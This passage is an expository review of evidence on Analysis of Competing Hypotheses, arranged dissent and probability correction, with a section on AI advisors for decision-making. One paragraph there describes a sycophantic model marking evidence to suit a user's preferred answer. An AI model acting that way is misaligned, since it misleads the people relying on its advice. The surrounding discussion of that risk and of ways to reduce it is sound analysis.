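Analysts often use a finer scale than plus and minus. In the version that Mandel and colleagues describe, they score each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent) and add up only the negative scores. Even if the lost customers count as −2 against H2, the manager's totals are −3 for H1 and −2 for H2, so retirement still ranks first. Including the positive scores would not change the order. To correct the ranking, the lost customers need about ten times the weight of any other item, because it takes more than ten items with a ratio of 1.25 to cancel one with a ratio of 10.

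Because ACH ignores positive scores, it can rank a hypothesis lower even when most of the evidence fits it well. Mandel and colleagues imagine five items of evidence, four of them highly consistent with hypothesis A and one highly inconsistent with it. For hypothesis B, one item is mildly consistent, one is mildly inconsistent and three are neutral. ACH ranks B above A because it counts only the inconsistent items, which give B a score of −1 and A a score of −2.

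They suspect that this rule comes from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas about falsification. He was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which no number of white swans can prove but a single black one refutes. Intelligence questions usually concern particular events, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and one contrary report seldom settles them. Similarly, the founders might want to retire and just happen to have lost some customers in the same year. Evidence that only makes a hypothesis less likely differs from supporting evidence in direction and perhaps in strength, so an analyst has no good reason to count one kind and discard the other.

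*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues more broadly that Heuer and his later co-author Randolph Pherson blamed analytic failures on emotion and psychological bias and neglected errors of logic. The manager's table illustrates the point, since an unbiased person could fill it in honestly, follow the counting rule and still get the wrong answer.

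Heuer's defenders can reply that he never meant the count to be final. He calls it "only a rough ranking", because some evidence matters more than the rest, and tells analysts that they must make the decision themselves. He also suggests that they may replace the plus and minus signs with the probability of seeing each item if the hypothesis were true. The two percentage columns in the manager's table contain those probabilities, and multiplying down each column and comparing the products gives the odds of 5.12 to 1. Alternatively, she could follow step 4 and delete the three weak items because they barely distinguish the hypotheses, so that the lost customers determine the result. But Mandel and colleagues point out that analysts get almost no guidance on which items to delete. Weak evidence can also add up, and twenty independent items as weak as these would outweigh the lost customers.

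Weighting therefore corrects the count, but ACH still has no step that makes an analyst consider how common each explanation is to begin with. If nine in ten owners who sell firms like this one are retiring, the odds on H1 start at 1 to 9, and the same evidence raises its probability to only 36%. Heuer also tells people who disagree with their own table's result that they must have left something out and should add it. Sometimes they have, but the advice is risky because a manager who wants the deal can follow it by adding reasons to believe in retirement until the table supports her view.

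### Assumptions, opposition and rival teams

A key assumptions check tests premises that nobody has examined. In the CIA primer's version, analysts review their current reasoning, write out every premise, challenge each one, and keep only those that must be true for the conclusion to hold. The manager might discover that her whole case depends on the competitor's engineers staying after the sale, which she has never asked about. The primer suggests that such a check could have stopped investigators in the 2002 Washington sniper case from narrowing their profile of the sniper too early.

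Devil's advocacy is for groups that strongly hold a single view. Someone builds the best possible case for an alternative, whatever they privately believe, so that the group has to defend a conclusion it has come to take for granted.

A premortem is a remedy for overconfidence in which people imagine that their plan has already failed and explain why. A team asked whether a deal could go wrong may answer that it probably won't, but if told to assume it did, the team has to come up with causes. The primer includes a similar technique called "What if?" analysis, in which analysts assume that an unexpected event has occurred and work out how it could have happened.

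Competing teams help guard against groupthink, the pressure within a group to agree, and against everyone relying on the same framework. In the primer's version, Team B, two separate teams analyse the same problem from opposing assumptions. An organisation can also let the teams work separately without giving either a position to defend.

These methods differ in how much they depend on what the decision maker already believes. A devil's advocate and a premortem both start from the favoured option, so if the manager turned against the deal, the advocate would have to argue for it. An ACH table should be the same whichever answer she prefers, and so should the arguments from two teams assigned to opposite sides. Because the advocate opposes whatever she favours, only the facts it raises should change her mind. She can treat the overall result of a well-made table as independent advice.

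### What an AI could do at each step

Trials with people have found little support for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), and the evidence on arranged dissent is mixed. An AI version might do better or worse, because it changes who does the work and how much effort it takes.

| Technique | Fault it targets | What an AI advisor could do |
|---|---|---|
| ACH | Accepting the first satisfactory answer | Propose rival hypotheses and fill in the table |
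| Key assumptions check | Unexamined premises | List what must be true for the plan to succeed |
| Devil's advocacy | Unchallenged agreement | Make the best case for another option |
| Premortem | Overconfidence in a plan | Explain how the plan came to fail |
| Competing teams | Reliance on one framework | Run separate analyses that cannot see each other |

Suggesting hypotheses is a promising place to start, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities and analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) cannot select an answer that nobody has listed. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested 15 models on 988 cases built from research papers, accident investigations, financial filings and similar documents. They removed the conclusions, asked the models for hypotheses, and had another model compare the results in pairs. Hypotheses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude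 Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked above those drawn from the experts' original documents.

The researchers then let the models choose from 12 structured techniques, including ACH, before answering. The effect ranged from a gain of 88 rating points for Kimi K2.5 to a loss of nearly 60 for Claude Opus 4.6, on a scale where about 360 points separated the best model from the worst. A model's original strength did not predict whether it would benefit. The techniques did harm partly by shrinking the set of candidate hypotheses, which ACH is meant to widen. A developer who adds ACH to a model's instructions therefore needs to check that it helps that model. Even a better list of hypotheses may not improve the decision of the person who reads it.

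A model can easily fill in the table, which people find tedious. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that extracts claims and evidence from a user's documents and arranges them in a table modelled on ACH, with the most diagnostic evidence first. The user can trace each item to its source, change the model's marks, or set an item aside to see what depends on it. In one of the paper's scenarios, an analyst asks whether the United States can close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. The documents contain much about American dependence on China, but almost all of it fits both answers. The analyst concludes that the evidence cannot settle the question and lists the factories and refineries to watch for, much as Heuer recommends in step 8.

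Another scenario shows why a model should do more than report how many pieces of evidence fall on each side. A researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients when doctors add it to an existing treatment. The system finds 16 pieces of evidence in favour and four against, but 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice. In the one large trial in patients, 27.7% responded to the combination and 36.0% to the existing treatment alone. Vink and colleagues wrote these scenarios themselves, and their only other evaluation was feedback from four professionals, so nobody yet knows whether the system leads users to better conclusions.

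Users who can change the table can also use it to protect their prior beliefs. A manager who wants the deal could set aside the lost customers as a temporary problem. A developer could reduce this risk by displaying the model's original marks next to her changes. A sycophantic model might also mark the evidence to suit her in the first place, which the developer could make less likely by having the model complete the table without knowing which answer she favours.

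A language model can quickly argue against a plan. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) gives an example in which a model read one paragraph about a business school's plan to use a billion-dollar gift to specialise in technology and entrepreneurship. The model produced 15 objections, including that a curriculum built on current trends could soon be out of date and that accreditation might be difficult. Human critics might need days to prepare such a case, and they may hold back for fear of giving offence. But the model would probably have found 15 objections to any plan, so the school can't judge its plan by how many there are. It has to check each one, and checking many weak objections could take time away from a serious one.

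To set up competing teams, a developer can run several AI agents in separate sessions. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes such a system for finding software faults in self-driving heavy vehicles. Each agent investigates the same incident with a different established method. One agent repeatedly asks "why?" to trace an effect back to its cause, and compares where the fault occurred with where it could have occurred but did not. Every agent must list evidence against its own explanation or state that it found none. The system ranks an explanation higher when agents using different methods reach it.

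How much agreement between agents should raise confidence depends on how independent the agents are. Two independent advisors who are each right 75% of the time give a combined likelihood ratio of 9 when they agree. If the second always repeats the first one's mistakes, the ratio is still 3, the same as for one advisor. Agents that run on the same model probably fall in between, even if they never see each other's work, because they were trained on the same data and may misread the same evidence.

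An advisor could also ask a manager for her probability estimate before giving advice. Heuer notes that "probably true" could mean anything from 55% to 85%, so a manager who starts with a vague feeling can easily persuade herself afterwards that she expected the result. Recording a number makes any change in her view visible and, over many decisions, lets her check her calibration, which is how closely her confidence matches how often she is right. The software should hide the number from the model that assesses the evidence, since it might bias the assessment. The model can then supply the likelihood ratios and leave the manager to combine them with her own prior, so that her experience isn't counted twice.

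The result depends on how accurate the ratios are. If the lost customers are only three times as likely under H1, rather than ten times, a manager who began 70% sure of retirement should end up about 60% sure instead of 31%. An advisor should show her that range, as Heuer's step 6 implies, and suggest that she call the customers. Asking her for a number first might also backfire if she then feels obliged to defend it.

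### The proposal for an AI "Chief Skeptic"

Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, retired lieutenant colonels who work at the US Army Command and General Staff College, combine several of these designs in *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). They worry that compliant assistants will reinforce the biases of military and political leaders, and propose a "Chief Skeptic" model that would use ACH to make leaders consider rival explanations. The model would also simulate ways a plan could fail and act as a "calibration governor", requiring a probability instead of phrases such as "it's likely".

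They use well-known disasters as examples. Before the Iraq War, they argue, the system would have confronted policymakers with the hypothesis that Saddam Hussein was bluffing about his weapons, a better explanation for the missing evidence. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, it would have asked for the probability of catastrophic failure given the temperature data on the shuttle's rubber seals. It would have asked the blood-testing company Theranos for its clinical trial results, and shown Kodak's managers what would happen to their film business if a competitor sold digital cameras.

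Woolley and McConnell report no experiment, and their examples cannot replace one because they are all decisions that turned out badly, where almost any objection looks wise in retrospect. To judge a Chief Skeptic, we would also need to know how many good launches, investments and military operations it would have stopped. Demanding a number might not have saved Challenger either, since managers who wanted to launch could have given a low one. Woolley and McConnell end by calling for a model that learns "how, when, and why to disagree", but they do not explain how it would learn the difficult part, which is when to disagree.

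## Does the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses reduce confirmation bias?

Experiments with people give little reason to think that ACH reduces confirmation bias. The most favourable experiment found a large reduction, but only among people who had never worked as intelligence analysts. Later trials, most of them larger, found no improvement in people's conclusions and a few signs of harm. ACH did help analysts recognise which evidence was most useful, but they did not use that knowledge to reach better conclusions.

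Few experiments have tested the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), although intelligence services teach it widely. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) counted six, described in seven articles, and concluded that ACH as a whole has little or no benefit, though parts of it might help.

### The first experiments

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) searched for experiments on the effectiveness of ACH and found only one, by Robert Folker of the US Air Force, although Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method "proven". They report that ACH helped Folker's analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another. Both problems had fewer than 20 items of evidence. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) later described the result more favorably, reporting that Folker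 had found a significant advantage over less formal approaches.

Cheikes and colleagues set a harder task, asking 24 employees of a research company to explain an explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. The US Navy had considered three causes: a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction produced a spark, or the gun captain hid a device among the bags. Nobody has settled the question. Participants read 60 items of evidence in four batches, and after each batch they divided 100 points among the three explanations. The first two batches favoured the ramming and the hidden device. Later evidence counted against both, and by the end the researchers thought friction had the best support.

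Half the participants learned ACH from a short tutorial and rated each item of evidence against each explanation as they read, from −2 to +2. The others read the evidence and filled in the same table at the end. How strongly an item supports an explanation should not depend on how much the reader already believes that explanation. The researchers therefore measured bias as the correlation between people's confidence in an explanation after one batch of evidence and the support they saw for it in the next, with zero meaning no bias.

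The correlation was 0.31 across all participants, 0.28 for ACH users and 0.36 for the others. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Participants usually agreed about which explanation an item of evidence favoured, and only 14 of 984 ratings pointed the opposite way from the researchers' own. But they gave an item more weight if they already preferred the explanation it favoured.

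The favourable result appeared when the researchers separated people by experience. Among those who had never been intelligence analysts, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. Among former and current analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, which was not a significant difference. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) is a journal article on the same experiment, so the two publications count as one result.

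The result is fragile. The figure of 0.77 comes from five people and 0.19 from seven. Each person contributed to nine correlations, and the significance test treated these as 108 separate observations, which makes the finding look stronger than it is. The correlation may also partly reflect something other than bias. A participant who knew about explosives could have had good reason both to favour friction early on and to take later evidence about friction seriously.

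ACH had a clearer effect on how people interpreted neutral evidence. When people without ACH read meaning into it, they took it as support for an explanation 61 times out of 78 (78%), compared with 53 out of 101 (52%) for ACH users. But people without ACH were just as ready to see support for explanations they did not favour, so this tendency was not confirmation bias. ACH also did not make people quicker to give up their first choice. After the final batch, ACH users gave an average of 47 points to the explanation they had first preferred, compared with 51 in the other group.

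Early evaluations of ACH software provide better evidence of whether people like the method than of whether it works. In *Evaluation of a Computer Support Tool for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (2004), Pirolli, Good and colleagues gave two intelligence cases to 25 students at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Twelve built their ACH tables with software and 13 used paper. The groups considered similar numbers of hypotheses and items of evidence, but the software users reported a lighter workload (3.9 versus 5.1 on a seven-point scale). Everyone used ACH, so the study could not compare it with ordinary analysis.

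A parallel study did make that comparison, with six naval reservists. Each solved one problem in the usual way and then another with the software. They considered more hypotheses with the software and expected it to improve their reports. However, they always used it second, after they had some practice, and six people are too few to support firm conclusions.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reviews two further experiments from this period. Convertino and colleagues had nine teams of three students use a shared version of ACH. All the teams stayed biased towards the hypothesis that the early evidence had favoured, but the bias was stronger in teams whose members began with similar beliefs. No team worked without ACH, so the experiment couldn't test whether ACH reduced the bias. Kretz and colleagues compared ACH with two other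 techniques among 27 junior engineers and found no consistent advantage.

### A trial with 50 intelligence analysts

The most informative test on working analysts is a randomised trial reported in two papers, one by Mandel and colleagues and one by Dhami and colleagues. The participants were 50 analysts with an average of 14 months' experience, who were on a training course at a British intelligence organisation. Half took a half-day class in ACH before the test and were told to use it. The other half took the class afterwards and could work as they liked.

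The analysts had to judge which of four imaginary tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 features were in each tribe, and which features the man had. For example, he was under 40, like 90% of the Conda tribe but only 10% of the Acanda. The scenario included a truth serum so that the analysts could rule out lies. With this information, Bayes' rule gives the correct probability for each tribe if the features are independent of one another within a tribe.

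The table below applies ACH to the same evidence, using the task's figures. A feature counts against a tribe if fewer than half of its members match the man on that feature.

| Tribe | Share of population | Features against | Probability from the features alone | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 5 | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 5 | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 5 | 33% | 46% |
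| Dengo | 45% | 7 | 15% | 31% |

The ACH count leaves three tribes tied for first place, even if the strongest mismatches count double. An analyst who weighed the features perfectly but ignored the population shares would choose Acanda, the least likely answer. ACH has no step for such background frequencies, so a defender could reasonably call the task unfair to the method, but these frequencies also matter in real decisions.

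Nine of the 25 ACH users (36%) correctly chose Conda, as did eight of the 24 analysts in the control group who gave an answer (33%). Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Three ACH users took the population shares into account, compared with 13 in the control group. Twenty ACH users ranked at least two tribes as equally likely, as did three of the 16 analysts in the control group who gave a full ranking.

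The analysts also gave a probability for each of the four tribes. These should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the control group. The probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it. Random numbers would have been off by 33. The control group did better on both measures, but either difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13 and p = 0.14).

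The trial is therefore weak evidence that ACH makes analysts worse, and fairly good evidence that it did not help them much on this task. The true effects that fit the data reasonably well (the 95% confidence interval) range from an error about two points smaller with ACH to one 11 points larger. ACH is meant to produce a ranking more than exact probabilities, so Mandel and colleagues also checked whether it improved the order in which analysts ranked the tribes. They found no significant difference.

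ACH did improve the analysts' judgments of how useful each feature was for identifying the man's tribe. The ACH group's ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the control group. This large difference suggests that taking one item of evidence at a time across all the hypotheses helps analysts judge how useful each item is, as Heuer hoped.

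In the control group, analysts who were better at judging the usefulness of evidence also gave more accurate probabilities, but in the ACH group there was almost no such relationship. Mandel and colleagues tentatively suggest that the method focuses analysts on comparing hypotheses within each row of the table, then leaves them with a crude sum for combining the rows. If they are right, the table might work better with another way to combine the evidence, such as software that multiplies likelihood ratios for the analyst, but the trial did not test that.

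### Uncertain evidence, deception and criminal cases

Supporters of ACH could object that real analysts rarely receive exact percentages from a source certain to be truthful. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, designed a task to meet that objection. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them to decide whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. In each of six cases, participants saw the result of a background check and claims from two informants. The check expressed probability in words such as "likely", and the informants were rated with the letter and number codes for reliability that NATO intelligence officers use.

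Before seeing any case, participants stated what probability each word or code suggested to them. Karvetski and Mandel could then calculate what each person should conclude from those probabilities. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75% and expects a poor informant to be right 55% of the time and an excellent one 95%. If the background check and the poor informant indicate that the suspect is a street artist, but the excellent informant says he is a gang member, they should be about 84% sure that he is in a gang.

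ACH users did no better than a control group on any test of consistency. Both groups gave the two possibilities probabilities that totaled well over 100%, and both reacted too weakly to the evidence. After rescaling to total 100%, their probabilities averaged only 13 points from 50%, while their own assessments of the evidence implied 33 points.

The six cases included three mirror-image pairs, in which the same evidence pointed to the opposite conclusion, so a consistent person would give mirror-image answers. ACH users' answers missed this standard by an average of 22 points and the control group's by 18, a small difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051). ACH users also let worthless evidence influence their tables. An informant they had rated as no better than a coin toss moved their scores about a third as much as one they considered certain to be right.

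These participants were not analysts, the cases had no independently correct answer, and no one had a reason to prefer the gang-member hypothesis to the street-artist one. The experiment is evidence against the claim that ACH makes reasoning more orderly, but it does not test whether ACH can weaken someone's attachment to a hypothesis they already favour.

Whitesmith (2022), in *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, tested the effect of ACH on confirmation bias more directly, using the version that the Cabinet Office teaches to British intelligence analysts and a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. ACH did not significantly reduce the proportion of people who showed confirmation bias, or the proportion whose judgements depended on the order in which they read the evidence. The possibility that someone was lying had the most influence on whether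 participants thought a piece of information was credible. The study had about a 78% chance of detecting a large effect but only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium one, so it could well have missed a moderate benefit.

Lawyers face a similar problem when an investigation settles on one suspect. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a case with a main suspect and let them choose six questions from a list of 24. Some students had learned about ACH, while others had received general information about biases. Both groups chose more questions that might clear the suspect than incriminate the suspect. Both also gave more importance to the exonerating answers and became less convinced of the suspect's guilt, with no difference between the groups.

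The comparison group did not show confirmation bias, so ACH could hardly have reduced it. The general information about biases may have prompted students to look for contrary evidence, or they may have done so anyway. Judges might behave differently. *Facilitating falsification in legal decision-making*, a thesis that includes research with judges as well as students, suggests that judges understand the need to test a theory against the alternatives but struggle to do it in practice.

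Mandel co-wrote the 2024 review and helped run three of the six experiments it covers. Two studies he did not run, Whitesmith's and the one with law students, also found no benefit, so that finding does not rest only on his work.

### Why the results differ

Small samples explain part of the disagreement. With five people in one group and seven in another, one or two unusual participants can create a large effect or hide one. Even the trial with 50 analysts was too small to distinguish a slight benefit from moderate harm.

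The researchers also meant different things by bias, and only some of them gave participants a favourite to defend.

| Experiment | Did participants have reason to favour an answer early on? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Cheikes and colleagues | Yes, the first evidence favoured two explanations | Whether belief affected the weight of new evidence |
| Mandel and colleagues, Dhami and colleagues | No | Accuracy, consistency and steps followed |
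| Karvetski and Mandel | No | Consistency of probabilities |
| Maegherman and colleagues | Yes, the case had a main suspect | Questions chosen and belief in guilt |

Dhami and colleagues split confirmation bias into five parts: overlooking alternative hypotheses, checking only whether evidence fits a hypothesis, ignoring how well it distinguishes between hypotheses, choosing an answer on supporting evidence alone, and planning to look only for further support. ACH helped with some of these but not others. Twenty of the 25 ACH users took some account of how well the evidence distinguished between the four tribes that served as hypotheses, compared with eight people in the control group. But ACH users were no more likely than the control group to list all four tribes, which the instructions had already named. When ACH users suggested what to look for next, they proposed 22 signs that would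 support their conclusion, 19 that would count against it and 27 that could do either.

Only five of the 25 ACH users followed the method's rule of counting inconsistent evidence alone, and 19 added up the evidence on both sides. The trial therefore didn't test ACH as Heuer designed it, but analysts who abandon the rule minutes after being told to use it will probably abandon it at work as well. Trent and colleagues found that army intelligence officers resisted ACH even after training and repeated reminders. Britain's defence intelligence handbook changes the rule so that analysts score how likely each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, then add up all the scores.

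Following ACH more strictly might not have helped. An analyst who applied the counting rule exactly in the tribe task would have reached a three-way tie, whereas adding up the evidence for and against each hypothesis at least uses all of it. An AI advisor could carry out every step of ACH reliably, but it would reach the same tie.

Many people in the control group also used a method similar to ACH. Sixteen of the group's 25 members drew a table without being prompted, and 14 of those put the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, as Heuer recommends. If drawing a table helps, it would have helped many people in both groups, so the trial measured what ACH adds to the habits of working analysts. A manager who would otherwise rely on her impression of the founders might gain more. The result for inexperienced people in the battleship experiment fits that idea, but a dozen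 participants are too few to establish it.

### Do analysts show the bias at all?

Heuer built ACH on the assumption that analysts cling to their first explanation. A 1989 experiment, which Cheikes and colleagues set out to replicate, supports that assumption. Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner showed pairs of US Army intelligence analysts a battlefield and asked which of three routes the enemy would use to attack. The analysts then received 45 reports. Nine supported one of the two most likely routes, nine supported the other, and the rest were neutral. Although the evidence was balanced, the analysts tended to become more confident in whichever route they had chosen first. They gave more weight to reports that supported it, often treated contrary reports as neutral, and sometimes dismissed them as enemy deception.

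Analysts did better in more recent studies. In the British trial, 20 members of the control group left a table or list showing how they had combined the evidence. Four counted only supporting evidence, and the other 16 considered both sides. Researchers later gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets similar problems, designed so that their choices would reveal which evidence they had used. About 66% combined supporting and contrary evidence, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% only on contrary evidence.

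The Dutch study suggests that focusing on contrary evidence, the habit ACH tries to teach, may make people less responsive to how credible the evidence is. When the researchers changed the evidence's credibility, 98% of those who considered both sides changed their answers accordingly. Only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence alone did, though that group had just nine people.

These findings are compatible with the army experiment because the tasks were so different. The Dutch participants received a table that already marked each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. They had no first impression to protect and did not have to interpret ambiguous reports. The army analysts had committed to a route in front of their partners and the researchers before the new reports arrived. Analysts may combine labelled evidence sensibly and still judge unlabelled evidence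 in favour of a view they already hold. Experienced analysts in the battleship experiment also showed some bias, though less than other participants (a correlation of 0.23 compared with 0.47).

The manager is more like the army analysts because she already favours the deal and must decide for herself whether the lost customers are a warning or a temporary problem. Evidence that professionals handle neutral puzzles well should not reassure her much.

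The layout of the table may matter too. Researchers gave 161 staff and students at a British university a problem with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence. Counting only the supporting evidence favored one hypothesis, while taking account of the contrary evidence favored the other. The hypothesis favored by supporting evidence alone was chosen by 62% of people with the standard ACH layout, 67% with the evidence as ordinary text, and 39% with the table turned on its side so that each hypothesis had its own row.

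Reading along a row may make it easier to take in all the evidence on one hypothesis before moving to the next. This is almost the reverse of Heuer's advice to consider one item of evidence at a time. Both could be right if people judge individual items better in Heuer's order but combine them better when reading one hypothesis at a time. The experiment used only one problem to detect the bias, and most participants were young women at one university, so other researchers would need to repeat it before anyone redesigned software around it.

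### Correcting and averaging probabilities

In the trial with 50 analysts, simple arithmetic improved the answers far more than ACH did. The analysts' probabilities added up to more than 100%, so Mandel and colleagues made the smallest adjustment that would bring the total to 100%, a method they call coherentization. If an analyst gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, for example, this means subtracting five points from each. Coherentization reduced the analysts' average error from 23 points to 15 and almost eliminated the difference between the ACH and control groups. Dividing each probability by the total, which is even simpler, reduced the error to 13 points.

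Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts then reduced the error to nine points, 61% below its starting level. Most of the gain came from the first few analysts, and an average of three was already much better than one.

The figure of 61% overstates the analysts' skill. After the first correction, a typical analyst still did slightly worse than someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25%, which would have produced an error of 13.5 points. Much of the later improvement came from averaging away extreme numbers, and Mandel and colleagues found that averaging random answers reduced their error by a similar amount. But averaging also brought the analysts' ranking of the tribes steadily closer to the correct order, which it did not do for random answers. The ranking improved because the analysts had noticed something real about the man, and averaging cancelled out their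 individual errors.

ACH may interfere with this process. In an experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, summarised by Karvetski and Mandel, people acting as analysts gave probabilities before and after using ACH. Their averaged answers were more accurate before they used it than afterwards, and the gap grew as the researchers averaged more people's answers. ACH users in that study also tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and making the overlap more obvious made this worse. The manager would make the same mistake by entering the lost customers in the table twice because two salesmen had mentioned them.

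Averaging cancels errors that go in different directions, but it does little to correct a bias that everyone shares. If the manager's five closest colleagues have also met the founders and liked them, the average of their estimates will be optimistic too. The trial shows that averaging can reduce noise, but it does not show how averaging affects confirmation bias, because nobody in the tribe task had any reason to want a particular answer.

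A different kind of recalibration uses a forecaster's past record. If events that an analyst calls 70% likely have happened 85% of the time, an organisation can raise the analyst's future estimates. Mandel and Barnes found that intelligence analysts' forecasts were too cautious, and that making them more extreme corrected much of the error. An intelligence service can collect the long record of numerical forecasts and known outcomes that this method requires, but a manager who buys one company in her career cannot.

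The US intelligence community has also tried a prediction market, in which analysts could see the combined forecast as they made their own. Stastny and Lehner found the market substantially more accurate than conventional analysis of the same questions. Averaging alone does not explain this success, since participants also shared information through the market.

Two kinds of training have also done better in tests than ACH has, though neither was compared with it directly. In an earlier study by Mandel, only 53% of intelligence analysts chose, on all eight problems, the option they had rated more probable. After a brief lesson in Bayesian reasoning with tree diagrams, 83% did. Morewedge and colleagues had people play a video game that measured their confirmation bias, explained it and let them practise avoiding it. One session reduced the bias for at least two months.

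### ACH as a record for reviewers

Defenders of ACH can accept most of these results and still argue for using it. Heuer recommends the method for controversial questions partly because it leaves an audit trail that shows others what the analyst considered and how he or she reached a conclusion. A board member who reads the table can see that the manager marked the lost customers as unimportant, and can ask why. That could be valuable even if filling in the table did not improve the manager's own judgement.

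An audit trail is useful only if the conclusion follows from it. Dhami and colleagues found that nine of the 25 ACH users reached a final conclusion that did not match their own revised tables. Only one applied the scoring scale consistently to all the evidence. In the control group, every conclusion that the researchers could check matched the analyst's working.

But they could check only 16 of the 25 people in the control group, compared with all 25 ACH users. In that sense ACH did make the work easier to inspect, and the tables revealed the mismatches. A reviewer who noticed a mismatch could send the report back, but one who glanced at a neat table and assumed it supported the conclusion would be worse off than a reviewer who had no table and asked questions.

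The scores can also hide agreement between analysts or make them seem to agree when they don't. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against hypothesis B. They differ only in how strong a conflict must be to score −2 instead of −1. All three give A a total of −5, but the first gives B −6, the second −5 and the third −3. A reviewer would see three different rankings, even though the analysts read the evidence the same way.

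None of these trials tested the audit trail by giving reviewers finished tables and counting the errors they caught. The closest evidence is a study by Murukannaiah and colleagues, which Dhami and colleagues describe. Twenty students used either ordinary ACH or a version that also asked them to write out their conclusions, their premises and critical questions about their arguments. Students who used the expanded version stated their assumptions more explicitly, and their reasoning was easier to repeat. A plus or minus sign in a table shows what an analyst decided about a piece of evidence but not why, and the reason is often what a reviewer most needs to challenge.

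## Do devil's advocates and other forms of arranged dissent improve human decisions?

Arranged dissent can improve human decisions, but the evidence is much stronger for some forms than for others. Asking people for specific reasons they might be wrong works better than telling them to be fair. Groups with an assigned critic tend to produce better plans than groups told to agree, although an assigned critic helps less than a colleague who really disagrees. Premortems make people less confident, but the best-known experiments on them did not test whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

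### Considering the opposite

In the simplest form of arranged dissent, a person argues against her own view. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested this in *Considering the opposite* (1984), which reports two experiments with 150 people. In the first, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it does not. People in this position usually find fault with the study they dislike and come away surer of their original view. The researchers told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. The second instruction reduced the bias more than the first.

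In the other experiment, participants chose questions to learn about a stranger's personality. Someone checking whether a person is an extravert tends to ask, for example, how she would liven up a party, and almost anyone's answer will sound extraverted. Again, prompting participants to think about the opposite personality worked better than asking them to be fair.

Telling people to be fair probably does little because they already think they are. The manager believes she is being fair when she treats the competitor's lost customers as a temporary problem. If she asks herself what she would have concluded had the competitor gained several large customers instead, she may realise that she would have taken this as strong evidence of a growing business. People can produce contrary reasons when required to, according to a review by the National Academies, so much of the difficulty is that they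 do not think to look for them.

No large direct replication of the 1984 experiments seems to exist, but related studies found similar effects. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) studied anchoring, in which a number people have just heard influences their own estimates. They asked car experts to value a used car after mentioning a high or low price, and the price had less influence on experts who first listed arguments against it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, had people answer general-knowledge questions and say how sure they were. Writing down reasons why their answer might be wrong improved their calibration, but listing reasons why it was right did not. The questions had correct answers, so the researchers could tell that confidence had become more accurate and not just lower.

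Asking people for more reasons against a belief can leave them more convinced of it. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list ways a past event could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten were more inclined to see the real outcome as inevitable than those who had to list two. Thinking of ten was hard, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other outcomes had been unlikely. Similarly, a manager who tries to find ten objections to her deal and gets stuck after four may conclude that the deal is sound.

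### Devil's advocates and rival plans

Management researchers have mostly tested devil's advocacy alongside dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival plan based on opposing assumptions. A devil's advocate on the manager's board would criticize the acquisition. In dialectical inquiry, a colleague might argue that the competitor's engineers will leave after the sale, so the company should build its own version of the product.

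Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry with groups that tried to reach a consensus. Groups using either method made better recommendations and identified better assumptions than the consensus groups. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of their groups' decisions. This matters in a company because the people who make a decision usually have to carry it out.

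Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared each group's work with the average quality of what its members had produced alone. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not. Disagreement seems to have helped groups use what their more capable members knew.

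Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the earlier experiments also favoured devil's advocacy. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it as finding that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk report that, in past research, both methods beat "expert-based approaches", in which decision makers get an expert's recommendation without any organised opposition to it.

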